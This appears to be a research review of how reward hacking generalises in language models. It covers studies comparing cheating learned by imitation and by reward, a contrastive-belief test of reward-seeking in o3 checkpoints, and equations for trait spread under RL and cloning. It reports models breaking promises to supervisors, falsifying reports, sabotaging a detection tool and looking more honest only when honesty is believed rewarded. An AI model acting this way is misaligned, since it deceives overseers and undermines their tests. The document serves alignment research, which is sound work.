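Models that learned to cheat on narrow tasks also behaved badly in unrelated ways, whether they learned from examples or from reward. This is fairly good evidence that neither imitation nor reward is necessary for cheating to lead to other bad behaviour. But the two studies don't show which method has the larger effect.

| | Taylor and colleagues | MacDiarmid and colleagues |
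|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Released chat models | Pretrained model, told about the cheats |
| Training tasks | Short, varied and low-stakes | Coding tasks from real RL runs |
| Source of the cheating answers | Written examples | The model's own attempts |
| Wider tests | Open questions, shutdown | Sabotage, questions about goals, agent tasks |

A released chat model has already had safety training, which might limit the spread or make it easier to notice. The tests also differ in the opportunities they give for bad behaviour, so the two studies' rates can't be compared. Some of the models on the RL route first learned about the cheats from synthetic documents, so that route isn't purely RL.

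Researchers could do better by recording the RL model's cheating answers and fine-tuning a copy of the model from just before RL on them until it cheats as often as the RL model. They would then give both models the same misalignment tests. If the copy was just as misaligned, learning from reward would have added no misalignment beyond what the copy learned from the answers. The researchers would need to filter out answers with openly malicious reasoning, because the copy might learn malice by imitating them.

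### Setting the grader against everyone else

A model can cheat out of habit without knowing what its grader rewards, or do honest work only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains how they measure it.

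They make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks, with no mention of the documents. For a feature f, the result is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

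A model that ignores both sides has a gap of about zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. For most comparisons, the researchers subtract log odds instead of rates, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Besides users, they set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law, which they included as a control because it has little relevance to a model writing code.

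Their first version, which taught the model one preference at a time, failed. For example, one model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. Given documents stating only that EU law preferred comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions. Putting two authorities in direct conflict removes that ambiguity. The documents also describe only what each authority prefers. If they described how AI models respond, a model could follow the grader just by imitating those models.

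To check the test, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't rule out some successful training in the other direction.

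### The trend in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

The gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three opponents. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, for example when users disagreed with EU law. This is the most useful control, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have responded more to those pairs too. The researchers also considered other explanations, such as longer reasoning giving later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and found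 that none accounted for the trend. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
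|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, so it would have looked better on an ordinary honesty test given under that belief.

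Reading the models' written reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting these mentions would have shown almost no change.

The trend may not occur in every RL run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this why their results differ, but the amount and variety of RL are obvious candidates.

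Using RL to train a model to cheat also raised the gap. Højmark and colleagues compared two models that Redwood Research had trained this way with the versions from before that training. For comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, in which training had produced less cheating. Højmark and colleagues didn't run the test on a model that had learned to cheat from examples. Running it on Taylor and colleagues' Qwen models would show whether learning to cheat from examples also makes a model more responsive to its grader, or only teaches it some ways to cheat.

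### Would the test mean the same for an imitator?

The test appears to work on imitators, since it worked on the models that please one authority, and those learned by SFT. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b to serve a particular authority, kept the runs in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction and present the loyalty as its own. They then trained a fresh copy to imitate the edited runs. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a model learned from reward, so the o3 result has to rest on the change between checkpoints of the same run.

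An imitator's result on this test depends on what varied in its demonstrations. Suppose a reward-seeking teacher always worked for a grader that rewarded comprehensions. A clone trained on its answers would learn to write comprehensions, but nothing in the data would teach it to stop if the grader began rewarding something else. The teacher would show a large gap and the clone a small one, even though both wrote the same code in every recorded case. If the teacher had worked for many graders that rewarded different styles, and the prompts identified the grader, the clone would have to learn how the teacher's style depended on the grader to predict its answers. Both would then show a large gap.

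A model could also learn to follow the grader from its pretraining data, which now include plenty of writing about reward hacking. A good predictor could use that writing to continue a coding session the way a reward-hacking model would. This is a version of the dispute over whether MemoryDT had its teacher's goal or only simulated an agent that did. Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since both models act on their beliefs about the grader. But a model that is only simulating a reward-seeker might stop if the prompt described a different character, while one shaped by millions of rewarded attempts might not.

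One could test this by measuring the gap in a pretrained model, its RL-trained successor and a clone of that successor, using several descriptions of the assistant in the prompt for each. If some descriptions removed the clone's gap but left the RL model's unchanged, the same score would mean different things for the two models.

The synthetic documents may also affect the two kinds of model differently. *Shallow Beliefs* warns that a model can appear to hold a belief from such documents, yet generalise from later training as if it didn't. Højmark and colleagues' test requires less, because the belief only has to affect behaviour on the next task, but they found that models rarely recalled the documents in some environments. A clone could therefore score near zero either because it gives no weight to the grader or because it didn't recall the documents, so its recall would have to be measured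 separately.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic trained linear probes on Claude Fable 5, a reward-trained model, and found that it represented tasks differently depending on how easily they could be exploited. This difference grew during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The natural comparison would be a model trained to imitate it, because the imitator might represent the grader only as well as predicting the answers requires.

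### Which traits spread under reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how RL makes some traits more common. A trait here is any property that an answer can have or lack, such as cheating, politeness or reasoning about the grader. A short equation describes the basic effect of reward on a trait.

Let q be the share of a model's answers that have the trait, and let Δ be the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of the rest. In an idealised form of policy-gradient training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to that probability and to how far the answer's reward exceeds the average. Adding this up over all the answers with the trait gives:

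rate of change of q = q(1 − q)Δ

The right-hand side is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. If Δ is positive, the trait spreads, whether or not anyone intended it. If Δ stays constant, the log odds of the trait rise by Δ per unit of training time. With Δ = 0.2, a trait that starts in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 23 units, and one that starts in 0.01% takes about 46. This is the same exponential reweighting as in the KL-penalised formula, with training time in place of 1/τ.

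A real network can't adjust each answer separately. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a corrected version for the start of training:

rate of change of the trait = Σ μₖ zₖ rₖ

Here zₖ and rₖ are the trait's and the reward's components along one direction in which the policy can change, and μₖ measures how readily the network moves in that direction. Without the μₖ, the sum would be the part of the covariance that the network can act on. Suppose that sum has two terms, 0.3 and −0.1. The covariance is then 0.2, so the simple equation predicts that the trait will spread. But if μ is 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second, the rate is 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07, and the trait initially becomes rarer. Reward therefore favours traits that covary with it along directions in which the network changes easily.

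*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This might happen because every kind of task reinforces a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, while a narrow cheat is reinforced only on the one kind of task where it works. Suppose both earn 0.1 more than an honest attempt, the habit starts out 10,000 times rarer than the cheat, and training lasts 120 units. With one kind of task, both gain 12 in log odds, so the habit remains 10,000 times rarer. With ten kinds of task, each narrow cheat gets only a tenth of the training and gains 1.2, while the habit still gains 12 and ends up about five times as common as each cheat.

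In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, however rare it was at the start, whereas in the coin experiments more variety fixed the problem. The difference is that variety removes a cue that works only in some levels, but doing what the grader rewards works wherever there is a grader. The growing gap in o3 is consistent with this account but doesn't test it, because it comes from one run in which nobody changed the variety of tasks.

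The starting model matters because the factor q(1 − q) is zero for a trait that never appears. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the resulting "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which strategies that are common before RL tend to gain the most from it. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that much of what RL did was select among strategies from the pretraining data, sometimes using different strategies for different problems. An earlier cloning stage can therefore determine which cheats are available for RL to reinforce.

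### What imitation selects for

The same idealised calculation for cloning gives a different equation. If a share d of the demonstrations have the trait:

rate of change of q = d − q

Behavioural cloning does not use reward. Cheating settles at its frequency in the demonstrations, just as the clone described earlier kept its demonstrators' 60/40 split. If none of the demonstrations contain cheating, it dies out. If 5% do, the clone cheats 5% of the time, whereas RL could raise that rate to nearly 100%.

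Developers often introduce selection into cloning when they choose the training data. Suppose 5% of a model's answers cheat, and an automatic check passes 90% of cheating answers but only 45% of honest ones. If an engineer trains only on answers that pass, the odds of cheating double, and cheating answers make up 9.5% of the training data. If the engineer then samples new answers from the resulting model and repeats the process, cheating reaches 63% after five rounds in total. Each round trains only by imitation, but the repeated filtering rewards cheating, much like the 1–0 Reinforce method in the experiments on forgetting. Distilling a reward-trained model also copies whatever behaviour its training selected.

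The cloning equation also assumes that traits can change independently, and Taylor and colleagues' results show that they can't. Their demonstrations contained harmless cheating but no talk of dictatorship, so d was zero for that second trait, yet GPT-4.1 talked about dictatorship more after training. The weights that make a model more likely to cheat presumably also affect its other behaviour, so training on one trait changes others. Traits also change together under reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues' tasks rewarded passing checks, but the model also sabotaged a detection tool, which the tasks didn't reward. Inoculation prompting reduced the sabotage without changing the reward for cheating.
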